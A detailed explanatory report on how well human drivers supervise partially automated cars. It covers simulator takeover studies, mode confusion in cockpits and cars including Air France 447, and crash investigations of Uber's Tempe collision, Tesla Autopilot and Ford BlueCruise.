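| 4.7 s | 2.7 s | 2.0 s |
| 7.1 s | 4.2 s | 2.9 s |
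| 9.6 s | 5.8 s | 3.8 s |

As with announced takeover requests, drivers reacted more slowly when they had more time but still kept part of the extra time as a margin. This pattern would arise if drivers let small signs of error add up until they were convinced they had to act.

Participants left the road in only 0.25% of trials, but their reaction times varied a lot, mostly from trial to trial in the same person. These within-person differences accounted for about 61% of the spread in predicted margins, and differences between people for only about 35%. If that holds on real roads, a company couldn't make its fleet safe just by selecting quick safety drivers, because even drivers who are usually quick would sometimes react slowly.

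### Thinking about something else, or looking at it

In half the trials, participants also listened to a stream of letters, pressing a button for certain ones and counting them. The task left their eyes and hands free to supervise the car. It cut the average margin by about a tenth of a second and made responses roughly 10% more variable. Drivers also turned the wheel about 12% less for a given margin.

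These effects are small, but they matter more for the slowest responses. Mole and colleagues used their statistical model to simulate new drivers, counting a takeover as unsafe if it came less than half a second before the car would leave its lane. For a failure with a 2-second time budget, the listening task raised the predicted rate of unsafe takeovers from 1.3% to 4.4%. For gentler drifts, with a budget of more than 4 seconds, it raised the rate from about 0.5% to 1.5%.

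They related these budgets to two ordinary British roads. On a rural bend with a radius of 500 metres, a car that goes straight on at 60 mph leaves its lane in 1.6 seconds. On a motorway bend with a radius of 2,000 metres, at 70 mph, it takes 2.7 seconds, so the 2-second case lies between the two.

The predictions assume that real drivers respond as quickly as people who had just practised on dozens of failures. An earlier meta-analysis estimated that surprise adds about a second to responses to takeover requests. With that extra second, the model predicts that the car would leave its lane in more than 75% of failures on both bends. On the rural bend, the formula gives an average margin of only 0.9 seconds, which is shorter than the added delay. But the extra second comes from experiments with announced failures, and Mole and colleagues didn't measure it. Leaving the lane also doesn't always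 lead to a crash.

Looking away has a larger effect than listening. In *Engaging in NDRTs affects drivers' responses and glance patterns* (NDRTs are non-driving-related tasks), Louw, Kuo and colleagues (2019) had 30 drivers supervise a car at 70 mph in a moving-base simulator. Participants completed two 12-minute drives, reading words aloud from roadside signs in both, which kept them looking up. In one drive, they also searched for upward-pointing arrows on a touchscreen. The automation switched itself off six times per drive with a barely perceptible nudge of the steering. The dashboard display changed, but there was no takeover request.

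Drivers eventually responded to all 360 failures, but many of their recoveries were late or clumsy. They took an average of 2.18 seconds to respond with the arrows task and 1.49 seconds without it (the paper's text swaps these figures, but its conclusions make the direction clear). The centre of the car crossed into another lane 50 times, 35 of them during the arrows task, which is roughly 20% of failures with the task and 8% without it.

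Drivers responded faster on curves (1.52 seconds) than on straight sections (2.41 seconds), where it was less obvious that the steering had stopped working. Even so, 32 of the 50 lane excursions happened on curves, because the car left its lane sooner and needed more correction.

Before a failure, drivers with the arrows task directed about 34% of their fixations at the road ahead, compared with about 75% without the task. In *Silent failure detection in partial automation as a function of visual attentiveness*, Schwarz, Gaspar and colleagues train a model on sequences of such glances and use it to simulate how long a driver's gaze would take to respond. They suggest refining the estimates with the time spent driving, the time of day and how common the behaviour is for that driver. The estimates could help determine when a driver's supervision is too weak for automation to continue. For instance,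 a 2-second glance at a screen that begins just as the steering fails would last longer than the total time available on the rural bend. The approach is less useful against expectation mismatch, because the Swedish drivers who crashed were looking in the right direction.

### Failures within minutes, not months

Louw and colleagues told participants in writing that the automation would fail without warning, and it failed about once every two minutes. Drivers also got faster with practice, from 2.21 seconds at the first failure of each type to 1.57 seconds at the third. The Leeds participants met a steering error in every trial. The people in these experiments were waiting for a failure, so their results are probably close to the best that a supervising driver can do.

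The stationary-object experiment is a better guide to surprise, because each driver met the object only once. For 16 of the 76 drivers, though, the car had already drifted out of its lane halfway through the drive, which hinted that it was fallible. *Detecting a Single Automation Failure* (2023) also suggests that expectations matter. In a simulation of air traffic control with one automation failure, people detected it better if it came when they expected failures to be more likely. A car owner who has driven through the same junction for a year without incident has learned not to expect a failure there.

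Half an hour of smooth driving left many of the Swedish drivers confident that the car would cope. Months of it would probably make more drivers confident, so the true crash rate for an obstacle like this could be higher than 28%. But the experiment may also have made people more passive than ordinary owners would be. They knew they were in a study, and with a safety driver in the back they could reasonably assume that Volvo would not let them come to harm. They were all Volvo employees, though none worked on automated driving, and may have had unusual faith in the product. An owner may see the car make many minor mistakes and learn to distrust it in certain places.

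The wide range of results changes the output of the residual-risk formula, which earlier used a 33% chance that a person misses a silent failure. If the system still announces 90% of failures and drivers mishandle 2% of those, the Swedish figure of 28% means that drivers miss or mishandle 4.6% of all failures. With the 1.3% that Mole and colleagues predict for practised, undistracted drivers with a 2-second budget, the total falls to 1.9%, nearly all of it from announced failures. With their 75% for surprised drivers, it rises to 9.3%. To choose a single number, an engineer therefore has to decide what kind of failure the driver will face and how surprised the driver will be. No experiment has yet measured the response of someone whose car has driven faultlessly for months.

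## Surveys, road studies and air accidents on mode confusion

The Swedish drivers who hit the stationary object mostly knew the automation was on, but expected too much of it. Drivers can also be wrong about whether it is on, or about who should be watching the road. These are all forms of mode confusion, a mistaken belief about what the automation is doing or who is responsible for driving.

| Mistaken belief | Example | Result |
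|---|---|---|
| The system is on, when it is off | The driver touches the brake pedal, which switches off the steering, and doesn't notice | Nobody is steering |
| The system can do more than it can | The driver sees a stationary lorry and waits for the car to brake | The driver acts too late |
| The car is responsible for watching | The driver of a Level 2 car reads a message | Nobody is watching the road |

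A clear dashboard light might be enough for a driver who wrongly thinks the system is still on, but it won't help one who reads the light correctly and wrongly expects the car to brake for a lorry.

### Mode errors in the cockpit

Much of the early research was on airline pilots. Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, describe a mode error as an action that suits one mode of a machine, taken while the machine is in another. Psychologists first studied such errors in word processors and other simple devices, which act only on command, but an aircraft's automation can change mode by itself, for instance when the aircraft reaches a preset altitude. Pilots therefore need "mode awareness", the ability to track what the automation is doing and anticipate what it will do next. Without it, they can cause an accident just by failing to intervene.

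Before a crash at Bangalore in 1990, a pilot selected a lower altitude while the aircraft was within 200 feet of the altitude entered earlier. Because the aircraft was so close to that earlier altitude, the selection also switched the automation to "open descent", a mode that idles the engines and ignores preset altitude limits. The aircraft descended steeply to keep up its speed without power. The crew didn't discover this until 10 seconds before impact.

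Sarter and Woods also had 20 airline pilots fly a simulated mission designed to expose gaps in their understanding. When they had to abort a take-off, 65% did not realise that the automatic throttle was controlling the thrust, so they left it on. Only four handled the automation completely correctly, and one of them was following the standard procedure without understanding why. Some pilots who had made the mistake could describe the active modes correctly afterwards, so they had the knowledge but hadn't been able to use it in time.

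These figures don't show how often airline pilots make such errors, because the researchers chose situations likely to produce them. Most of the trouble came in unusual, urgent situations, which is also when a car is most likely to need its driver.

*Modes in Supervisory Control Systems* traces mode problems to misidentifying the current mode, not understanding how it behaves, and not predicting what it will do. Car owners may also not know that they have to supervise the automation, which airline pilots know is part of their job.

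### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris at night, with two co-pilots in the cockpit while the captain rested. Ice crystals probably blocked the Pitot probes, the tubes that measure airspeed, and the speed readings became wrong. The aircraft stalled, meaning that its wings met the air at too steep an angle to hold it up, and all 228 people on board died. The BEA, the French air accident investigator, reconstructed the sequence from the flight recorders in its *Final Report on the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012).

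| Time since the autopilot disconnected | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 s | One co-pilot takes the controls and soon starts pulling the nose up |
| 11 s | The other says they have lost the speeds, then mentions "alternate law" |
| 31 s | The left-hand speed display becomes correct again |
| 46 s | A stall warning begins and sounds continuously for 54 seconds; the pilot flying keeps pulling up |
| 1 min 37 s | The captain returns; the aircraft is soon falling at about 10,000 feet a minute |
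| 4 min 23 s | The aircraft hits the sea |

A pilot had the controls within seconds, which is an excellent response by the usual measure of takeover time. But the crew also needed to know that the speed readings were false. The flight control computers' check for blocked probes had triggered. The cockpit screen listed the consequences, such as the loss of the autopilot, but no message identified the cause.

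One consequence that night was a change of mode from "normal law", in which the control software keeps the pilot from stalling the aircraft, to a form of "alternate law" without this protection. Although the other co-pilot had read the change aloud, BEA thinks the pilot flying may not have understood what it meant, and may still have held the common belief that the aircraft could not stall. A stall warning would have made no sense to a pilot who believed that.

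The displays may have made things worse. One message gave a maximum speed but no minimum, which could suggest that the danger was flying too fast. The flight director, a pair of bars that guides the pilot's steering, disappeared and came back several times. Just before the long stall warning, it returned in a different mode, with a target climb of 1,400 feet a minute, and neither pilot called out the change.

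Even the stall warning became misleading. It stopped when the measured speeds fell so low that the computers rejected the data, although the aircraft was still deeply stalled. When the pilot correctly lowered the nose, the data became valid and the warning started again. At least twice, he reacted by pulling the nose back up.

Much of this is BEA's inference, because the recorders captured what the pilots did and said but not what they believed. Mode confusion was one of several causes. The pilots were also startled, coordinated badly, and had no practice in flying by hand at high altitude. Other crews who lost their speed readings in cruise also tended to dismiss the stall warning, and none in the incidents BEA studied applied the emergency manoeuvre for false speeds. None of those incidents involved a serious departure from the flight path. Confusion was common among crews in this situation,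 but on Flight 447 it was fatal because the pilot kept pulling up.

A driver has far less training than these pilots and has seconds, not minutes, to react. But a driver can usually see the road, while the pilots were in cloud at night and depended on their instruments. A takeover request that named the failed sensor might still save a driver some time, although in DEKRA's experiment such a message made little difference to where people looked afterwards.

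### What owners think their cars can do

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body funded by insurers, surveyed regular users of Level 2 systems, about 200 each for Cadillac's Super Cruise, Tesla's Autopilot and Nissan's ProPILOT Assist. IIHS's *Despite warnings, many people treat partially automated vehicles as self-driving* (2022) reports that 53% of Super Cruise users, 42% of Autopilot users and 12% of ProPILOT Assist users said they were comfortable treating the car as fully self-driving.

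The headline slightly overstates this. Mueller, Cicchino and Calvanelli (2022), in *Habits, attitudes, and expectations of regular users of partial driving automation systems*, describe the same people as comfortable letting the system drive without having to watch the road. That is a problem in a Level 2 car, but it isn't quite a belief that the car needs no driver.

With 200 people per group, chance can't explain why the Nissan figure is so much lower, but the actual cause is harder to identify. Super Cruise lets drivers take their hands off the wheel for long periods, and its advertisements showed them clapping along to a song. The owners also differed. Super Cruise users were mostly male and over 50, and people who want a car that drives itself may choose a Cadillac or a Tesla in the first place.

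Some owners were confused about whether their system was available. Autopilot and Super Cruise lock out drivers who repeatedly ignore warnings. Around 40% of their users said the system had at some point switched off and would not restart, but IIHS found that some of these users had mistaken a temporary suspension for a lockout.

According to IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged*, most drivers believe they can make small steering adjustments without switching their system off, whether or not that is true of their car. Nissan's system allows this, but as of the 2022 survey, Autopilot's lane centring switched off when the driver steered. A Tesla driver who nudged the wheel to avoid a pothole could therefore have thought the car was still steering when it wasn't. Mueller, Montgomery and colleagues (2024) surveyed 1,260 owners for *Design intent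 gets lost in translation* and found that many people whose systems required hands on the wheel thought they could let go for extended periods.

Surveys can't show how these people drive, because someone who feels comfortable looking away may seldom do it, and someone who texts at the wheel may not admit it. Recordings of real driving give the surveys some support. *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2025) summarises a four-week trial with a Volvo S90 in which volunteers became more likely to disengage visually or manually with the Level 2 system on than in manual driving, but only in the later part of the trial. Recordings can't show what drivers believe, though, and a driver who picks up a phone may know whose job it is to watch the road.

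### Confusion recorded on the road

For *Driver trust & mode confusion in an on-road study* (2020), Wilson and colleagues rode along with 21 people driving a Level 2 car on a public highway and asked them what they thought was happening. Some drivers thought the automation was on when it was off, and found out only when the car did not slow down as they expected.

Kim, Novakazi and Karlsson (2025), in *Is conditionally automated driving a bad idea?*, studied what happens when one car offers both Level 2 and Level 3. Sixteen people drove a Volvo XC90 on a city highway in Gothenburg for about 45 minutes while thinking aloud. Level 2 was a working driver-assistance system. For Level 3, a concealed driver in the back seat took over. Before the drive, participants heard how each mode worked and that they remained responsible in Level 2.

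| What drivers did | Occasions | Drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Switched off Level 2 by accident | 6 | 3 |
| Tried to start Level 3 where it wasn't available | 19 | 4 in the paper's text, 15 in its table |
| Took their hands off the wheel in Level 2 | 11 | 5 |
| Kept their hands on the wheel in Level 3 | 12 | 3 |
| Were unsure of the mode after a takeover request | 3 | 3 |

Not all of this behavior is confusion. On two of the 11 hands-off occasions, the driver's hands hovered near the wheel, as if the driver were testing what the car would do. Holding the wheel in Level 3 is harmless in itself.

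Uncertainty after a takeover request is more worrying. Two of the three drivers expected the car to return to Level 2, which they had used before, but it returned to manual driving. Until such a driver realises the mistake, nobody is steering. All three cases followed the driver's first request, so people may learn quickly. However, an owner's first request may come at motorway speed with nobody else in the car to help.

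In *Mind Over Matter*, Novakazi, Kim and Karlsson (2025) looked for the causes of the errors in these drives. They counted 25 cases of mode confusion among eight of the drivers and attributed 24 to a misunderstanding of what each system was for. Some thought Level 2 was a hands-free system. Others kept supervising in Level 3, and one said, "I consider myself responsible 100% of the time."

That mistake can lead to a dangerous one, even though it sounds safe. When the car prompted them to take over from Level 3, two drivers only adjusted their grip because they assumed they had been holding the wheel wrongly. They should have pressed two buttons to take control. In a real Level 3 car that needed button presses, they would have had their hands on the wheel and their eyes on the road without having taken over.

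### Displays and training

The Gothenburg drivers used two dashboard displays, an older one that had caused misunderstandings in an earlier study and a redesign with more explicit prompts. Novakazi and colleagues counted 10 cases of mode confusion with the old display and 15 with the new one. This suggests that a clearer display won't solve the problem alone. It doesn't show that the new display was worse, because they didn't design the study to compare the two and a few drivers produced most of the cases.

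With the new display, Kim and colleagues also recorded fewer attempts to start Level 3 where it was unavailable, three compared with 16 for the old display. They were reluctant to attribute the difference to the redesign because they found no evidence that it made it any clearer when Level 3 was available.

Adding sound doesn't always help either. In Wilson's study, drivers didn't notice they had accidentally switched the automation off, even though the car gave a visual and audible signal. Sarter and Woods suggested signals that pilots could feel, and displays showing what the automation had recently done and was about to do. A display of what the automation was about to do might have helped the drivers who expected to return to Level 2.

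The evidence for training is somewhat stronger. Kim and colleagues cite several studies in which trained drivers made fewer mode errors than untrained ones. IIHS's *New studies highlight driver confusion about automated systems* (2019) describes an experiment in which 80 volunteers, half of whom had received a brief lesson on the dashboard icons, watched videos filmed from the driver's seat of a Mercedes. Most of the untrained volunteers struggled to tell when lane centring was inactive, while many of the trained ones could tell. But even trained volunteers often couldn't explain why it was inactive, and most people in both groups struggled to understand what was happening when a vehicle ahead was too far away for the system to detect.

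Watching a video is also easier than driving. A driver may remember a showroom lesson but fail to apply it on the road, like the pilots who could explain the throttle afterwards. All 16 people in the Gothenburg study had just received instructions.

### Fewer modes and shared steering

A carmaker could instead remove some of the modes. Kim and colleagues describe a 2018 study by Feldhütter and colleagues in which people who alternated between Level 2 and Level 3 made more mode errors than when they had only Level 2. This is the most direct evidence that offering both in one car causes confusion. Selling cars with only one of the two could prevent this, but the owner of a Level 3 car without Level 2 would have to drive manually wherever Level 3 was unavailable. Sarter and Woods recognised that customers' differing demands make it hard for designers to cut modes.

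A simpler change would be to make every takeover end in the same mode. Kim and colleagues recommend a consistent rule and cite a survey in which drivers preferred to go from Level 3 straight to manual driving. But the car in Gothenburg already switched straight to manual driving, and it still surprised two people.

Level 2 systems could also stay on when the driver steers. According to IIHS, owners of cars with such systems were 40% to 48% less likely than other owners to say they would keep their hands off the wheel. These figures again reflect what people say they would do. But shared steering also removes one way of switching the automation off by accident, so it should reduce confusion even if drivers hold the wheel no more often.

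### Showing how confident the system is

Carmakers could also show drivers how reliable the system currently is. Such a display helped in Hopkins's experiment, but it could mislead drivers when its estimate is wrong.

Pilots could easily read the flight director on Air France 447 as a display of confidence, although it was not meant as one, because its bars disappeared when its data became unreliable and returned when the computers accepted the data again. BEA concluded that this made the bars more believable when they came back. A confidence display in a car could also falsely reassure the driver if low sun made the camera miss a lorry without lowering the software's estimate of its own reliability.

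### Names that promise too much

In the other 2019 study that IIHS describes, more than 2,000 drivers answered questions about Level 2 systems based only on the systems' names. Forty-eight percent thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel with "Autopilot", compared with at most 33% for Super Cruise, Traffic Jam Assist, Driving Assistant Plus or ProPILOT Assist. Six percent thought it would be safe to nap with Autopilot on, compared with 3% for the others.

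Because participants did not know which company made each system, the survey isolates the effect of the name better than the owner surveys do. A name can give people the wrong first impression. The trade magazine Automotive Fleet reported a survey in which only a third of Americans said that a car with "full self-driving capability" would need constant attention. At the time, California was accusing Tesla of false advertising over the phrase.

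Restrictions on names should therefore reduce misunderstandings among people who have never used the system, but their effect on experienced owners is less certain. In the 2022 survey, regular users of Super Cruise were more comfortable not watching the road than users of Autopilot, although the name "Autopilot" had misled more people in 2019. The owners had also learned about their systems from advertisements and from the car, which may have driven them for months without a serious mistake. None of these surveys tested whether people drive more carefully after a company changes a system's name.

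## Crash investigations and road records with a driver in the seat

Crash investigators can often work out what a driver was doing when an automated system failed on a public road. One of the most detailed records comes from Tempe, Arizona, where an Uber test car killed a pedestrian on the night of 18 March 2018.

### Six seconds in Tempe

The car was a Volvo XC90 fitted with Uber's automated driving system. A safety driver sat alone behind the wheel. The car was travelling at about 72 km/h on a lit road when a woman pushing a bicycle crossed in front of it, more than 100 metres from the nearest crosswalk.

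The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents but does not regulate carmakers. The timeline below comes from the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

| Seconds before impact | Driving system | Safety driver |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | – | Looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Radar detects the woman; software classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
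| 5.2 | Lidar detects an "other" (unknown) object and the software predicts that it will stay still | Looking down |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Classification switches between vehicle and unknown object | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Reclassifies her as a bicycle that will stay still, then as one moving along the next lane | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Unknown object, partly in the car's lane; software plans to steer around it | Looking down |
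| 1.2 | Bicycle in the car's path; the software recognises an emergency and suppresses braking for 1 second | Looking down |
| 1 | Still suppressing braking | Looks up |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans a gentle slowdown | Looking ahead |
| 0.02 | – | Starts to steer, at 63 km/h |

The safety driver braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

The sensors detected the woman from more than 100 metres away. The software predicted where an object would go from its type and earlier positions, but it discarded those positions whenever it reclassified the object. It also treated unknown objects as stationary, and Uber had not programmed it to expect pedestrians to cross away from a crosswalk. Each time it reclassified the woman, it therefore treated her as a new object that didn't seem to be in the way. The system reported no fault during the trip.

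Uber had added the one-second delay because it worried that false alarms could make the car brake violently for no reason. During that second, the software was supposed to check the hazard or the safety driver was supposed to act, but the car gave no alert. Afterward, the car would brake hard only if that would avoid the collision completely. It was too late for that, so the software planned a gentle slowdown, which may not have started before the driver took the wheel.

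A rough calculation suggests that removing the delay would have made little difference by itself, because Uber also limited how quickly braking could build up. Under that limit, if the car had started to brake 1.2 seconds before impact, it would have hit the woman at about 56 km/h. With the faster build-up that Uber allowed after the crash, the speed would have been about 38 km/h. The bigger failure was that the software took more than four seconds to determine that she was in the car's path.

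A driver who was watching the road would have had a reasonable chance of stopping in time. The car came out of a curve 3.9 seconds before impact, about 74 metres from the woman, and a driver looking along the road would then have had her in view. The NTSB calculates that the car would have stopped in time if full braking had begun within the next 1.9 seconds. That estimate seems cautious, because the car needed only about 22 metres to stop, which would have left about 2.5 seconds to start braking. Dashboard video shows the woman only in the last two seconds, but a police officer who later drove the same car slowly along the same road at night could see a stand-in for her from 194 metres.

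Still, an attentive driver might not have avoided the crash. The drivers in the Swedish test-track experiment had about 3 seconds, and nearly all were looking at the road, yet more than a quarter hit the object. NTSB says only that an attentive driver would "likely" have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity.

### What Uber did about supervision

The safety driver's phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. While the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards the phone. Her longest look lasted 26.5 seconds and happened on an earlier lap, on the stretch of road where the car later crashed. She had completed the route 73 times in automated mode, and Uber's fleet had driven it about 50,000 times.

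Uber had trained the operator in a three-week course that included closed-track practice with motorised dummies that stepped into the road. It required operators to hover their hands over the wheel and a foot over the brake, and it banned phones. Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber caught 18 operators breaking the phone rule. It retrained nine and dismissed the other nine.

A camera in every car filmed the operator, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings, usually only after somebody reported a problem. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed this driver's video before the crash. She had never been disciplined, and had received an award for her performance in late 2017.

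About five months before the crash, Uber had also cut the crew from two people to one. The second person sat in the passenger seat and noted unusual events on a laptop. A simpler tablet let the driver do this too, so Uber could put more cars on the road. The NTSB argues that the second person had been a safeguard, both as a second observer and as a reminder to the driver to do the job properly. The laboratory evidence on pairs of observers is mixed, but a colleague in the next seat would surely have noticed a television show playing.

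Uber had also switched off the Volvo's factory emergency braking, because its radar could interfere with Uber's. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement with that system on. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 16 km/h in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, so it probably overstates the system's performance a little, but closed-course tests by a British research centre also found that the standard car either avoided a dummy or slowed down a lot.

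The software misinterpreted the scene and did not detect its error. Its alert came a fifth of a second before impact, and the driver, who was supposed to catch failures the software did not flag, was watching something else. The NTSB named the driver's inattention as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and oversight among the contributing factors.

After the crash, Uber made four changes that had been available beforehand. The company put two people back in each car, kept Volvo's emergency braking on, removed the one-second delay, and installed cameras that alerted the operator and a supervisor when the operator looked away for several seconds.

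### Autopilot crashes with the hazard in plain view

One crash can show how a backup fails, but not whether the failure is typical. In its investigation of Tesla's Autopilot (EA22-002), NHTSA reviewed 956 crashes in which someone had initially alleged that Autopilot was in use (*Additional Information Regarding EA22002*, 2024).

NHTSA excluded 377 of the crashes because another vehicle was at fault, Autopilot was not fully engaged or relevant, or the evidence was unclear. In 211 of the remaining crashes, which killed 14 people, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle, person or object in its path.

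The agency had enough data on 109 of the frontal crashes to estimate how long the hazard would have been visible to an attentive driver.

| Time the hazard was visible | Crashes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds or more | 19 | 17% |
| 5 to 10 seconds | 40 | 37% |
| 2 to 5 seconds | 42 | 39% |
| Less than 2 seconds | 8 | 7% |

In more than half of these crashes, the driver had at least 5 seconds to respond. The agency could identify the driver's response in 135 incidents. In 82% of them, the driver braked less than a second before impact or not at all. In 78%, the driver steered that late or not at all.

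Earlier in the investigation, Fortune (2022) reported that Autopilot had stopped controlling the vehicle less than a second before impact on average. In crashes captured on video, drivers should have been able to see the emergency vehicles for an average of eight seconds. In many cases their hands were on the wheel, as Tesla required.

NHTSA concluded that drivers were not engaged enough, even though they had met Tesla's own engagement checks. Some were probably looking away. But investigators can't tell from a record of late braking whether a driver was reading a message or watching the obstacle and waiting for the car to brake, as many of the Swedish drivers seem to have done.

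The files also contain real examples of the mode confusion that owner surveys had suggested. In 111 crashes, the driver appears to have accidentally switched off the automated steering while the cruise control stayed on. NHTSA examined 55 of these crashes in detail, and 43 of them happened less than five seconds after the driver overrode Autopilot by steering. Unlike the other manufacturers' systems that the agency tested, Autopilot did not resume lane centring by itself after the driver steered.

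### A recall and an inquiry into the recall

In its closing summary, NHTSA said Autopilot's controls on driver use were too weak for a system whose strong authority over the car encouraged drivers to trust it. Tesla filed a recall on 12 December 2023 for all its models with any version of Autopilot, about two million vehicles. The company accepted that the system's controls "may be insufficient to prevent driver misuse".

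NHTSA published its crash analysis on 25 April 2024 and opened an inquiry the same day into whether the recall had worked. *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) lists 20 crashes that had prompted concern, along with early tests of updated cars. Part of the remedy took effect only if the owner opted in, and drivers could easily reverse it. An opt-in remedy is poorly suited to protecting overconfident drivers, since the most confident are the least likely to opt in.

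The twenty crashes show that the update did not eliminate these kinds of crash. To find out whether the recall failed, the agency would also need to know how many crashes to expect from two million cars over the same distance without the update.

The Autopilot review also included 75 crashes with a test version of Full Self-Driving. NHTSA later opened an investigation of that system in poor visibility, described at the start, and was still requesting data from Tesla in the summer of 2026.

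### Two Ford crashes with a camera on the driver

Car companies often propose driver-facing cameras to address inattention. NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) describes two crashes in early 2024 involving cars with such cameras. Each car was a Ford Mustang Mach-E using BlueCruise, a Level 2 system that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on certain motorways while a camera checks where they are looking. Both cars hit stationary vehicles at night, and neither the driver nor the car braked in either crash.

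| | San Antonio, Texas | Philadelphia, Pennsylvania |
|---|---|---|
| Speed (limit) | 120 km/h (113) | 117 km/h (72, in roadworks) |
| Longest time the stopped car could have been in view | About 12 seconds | About 5 seconds |
| Driver in the last 5 seconds | Mostly looking at the central screen, probably for directions | Facing forward, probably using a phone held in line with the road |
| Camera system's assessment | Attentive | Looking ahead |
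| People killed | 1 | 2 |

In San Antonio, the system warned the driver 29 seconds and 8 seconds before the crash that he was looking away. It issued a warning only after a driver had looked away for 5 seconds straight, and a 0.2-second glance at the road reset the timer. A driver could therefore look away for 96% of a journey without triggering a warning. This driver looked ahead for no more than about one of the last five seconds, in several short glances, and the software still rated him as attentive with medium to high confidence.

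In Philadelphia, the driver was probably looking at a phone in front of the windscreen. The camera could detect that her face and eyes pointed towards the windscreen, but not what she was looking at. She was also drunk, with a blood alcohol level that the NTSB estimates was about twice the legal limit. Ford had not designed the camera system to detect impairment.

The second crash, in Philadelphia, is weaker evidence about how much time drivers need. Another car swerved out of the way shortly before the crash and may have blocked the driver's view, so she could have had much less than 5 seconds to respond. At the speed limit, she would have had up to 7.9 seconds.

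Ford had also designed the car's adaptive cruise control so that, above 105 km/h, it did not slow down for a vehicle that its sensors had never registered as moving. Like Uber, Ford was worried about false alarms, in this case sudden braking for signs and bridges. The owner's manual did not state this rule, and most owners would be unlikely to guess it. A separate emergency braking system remained on in both cars, but Ford told investigators it wouldn't expect such systems to reach the confidence level needed to brake in those conditions.

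The driver was therefore the only backup when the car approached a stopped vehicle at motorway speed, and hadn't been clearly told so. A driver whose car had slowed for moving traffic for months might reasonably expect it to slow for stationary traffic too.

NTSB recommended that Ford's monitoring system add up short distractions over a longer period and detect whether the driver is looking at the road or at a phone in front of it. Better emergency braking would help even when the driver does nothing. From September 2029, a federal standard will require most new cars to avoid hitting stationary vehicles at up to 100 km/h, and to at least start braking at up to 145 km/h. In an NTSB example, braking cuts the impact speed from 119 km/h to about 63 km/h, which lowers the risk of serious or fatal injury from about 76% to less than 1%, according to a study NTSB cites.

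### Records of drivers who did take over

Crash investigators study the failures of human backups, while test fleets keep records of their successes. California requires companies testing automated vehicles with safety drivers to file yearly reports of disengagements, which occur when the automation hands control to the driver or the driver switches it off.

Takeover times from road tests can look very good. Liang and colleagues cite Favarò and colleagues (2019), who reported 1,143 takeovers from four manufacturers, whose average times ranged from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds. Liang and colleagues calculate an overall average of 1.14 seconds, less than half the 2.72 seconds for the mostly simulator-based studies described earlier.

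The overall average of 1.14 seconds depends heavily on which manufacturers supplied the cases, and it mostly describes the faster ones. One of the four manufacturers averaged 3.10 seconds and none averaged below 0.83, so a simple average of the four would be at least 1.40 seconds. The overall figure must therefore be weighted towards manufacturers with more takeovers, and the slowest can have supplied at most about 14% of them.

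The Uber driver's response to an earlier disengagement would have looked good in such a data set. About 19 minutes before the fatal crash, the system alerted her that it was disengaging, and she took control 3 seconds later. She recorded the event on the tablet and soon switched the automation back on. The system did not alert her to its failure before the crash, and she missed it.

In the crash, the car sounded its alert 0.2 seconds before impact and the driver started to steer 0.18 seconds later, faster than any of the four manufacturers' average takeover times. The driver had looked up before the alert, so she was probably reacting to the woman and not to the sound. A fast takeover time shows little unless the record also includes how much time remained and what happened next.

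Test-fleet records probably overstate how well human backups perform. The drivers are employees whose job is to watch the road, and they often have training and keep their hands close to the wheel. They may also know where their prototype tends to have trouble, because they repeat the same routes and discuss its faults with colleagues.

The more serious problem is that the recorded times leave out drivers who miss a software error. Nothing is recorded if the error ends harmlessly, and a crash report is filed if it ends in a crash. The average recorded time is therefore shorter than it would be if those drivers were included.

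Companies compile their own disengagement reports and have to judge which disengagements count. The number of disengagements per kilometre is also a poor measure of the driver's performance. It may fall because the software has improved, because the company chose easier roads or because drivers have stopped noticing errors. A cautious driver who takes over early and often raises the number, which makes the same software look worse.

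These records are still useful for finding faults in the software, since engineers can study the situation in which each disengagement happened. They also show that trained people often respond quickly when they are watching, but not how often those people stop watching.

### Level 3 cars and robotaxis with a monitor

We can learn little about the fallback-ready user from Level 2 crashes or test-fleet takeovers. Better evidence could come from Level 3 cars sold to the public. When the NTSB finished its Tempe investigation in 2019, no manufacturer was selling a car in the United States that allowed the driver to stop watching the road. Mercedes-Benz and BMW have since sold systems that allow this, called Drive Pilot and Personal Pilot L3 respectively.

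A clean crash record for these cars would be encouraging but hard to interpret, because they operate only on certain motorways and at limited speeds, which makes each takeover easier. The useful figures would be how many requests the cars issued, how many were unplanned, how quickly owners responded, and how often the car had to stop itself because nobody responded. Planned requests at the end of a motorway should not count as evidence about sudden sensor failures.

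Robotaxis with a company employee aboard are closer to the Uber case. Tesla began its robotaxi service in Austin, Texas, in June 2025 with safety monitors in the cars. The company had asked regulators to keep parts of its crash reports confidential, but the details are now public. Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* describes two crashes in which Tesla's cars clipped other vehicles' mirrors and one in which a car hit a dog that ran into the road. In two other crashes, a remote operator was driving while a monitor sat behind the wheel.

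Those two cases cast particular doubt on the idea that a person aboard provides a second check. If a remote operator has taken control at the monitor's request, the monitor may assume that the operator can see the kerb or the barricade, while the operator may be relying on the monitor.

The robotaxi reports are too few and too varied to give a failure rate for monitors. A dog running into the road may leave nobody time to react, while a clipped mirror involves a gap of a few centimetres that a monitor could easily misjudge from inside the car. Determining whether monitors make the service safer would also require the distance driven and the number of successful interventions.

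### The crashes that did not happen

Suppose two fleets each have ten crashes in a year. In the first, the automation failed to respond to 10,000 hazards and the drivers caught 9,990. In the second, it failed to respond to 20 and the drivers caught 10. The first group of drivers succeeded 99.9% of the time and the second only 50%, but their crash files could look identical, because each would cover ten drivers who acted too late or not at all.

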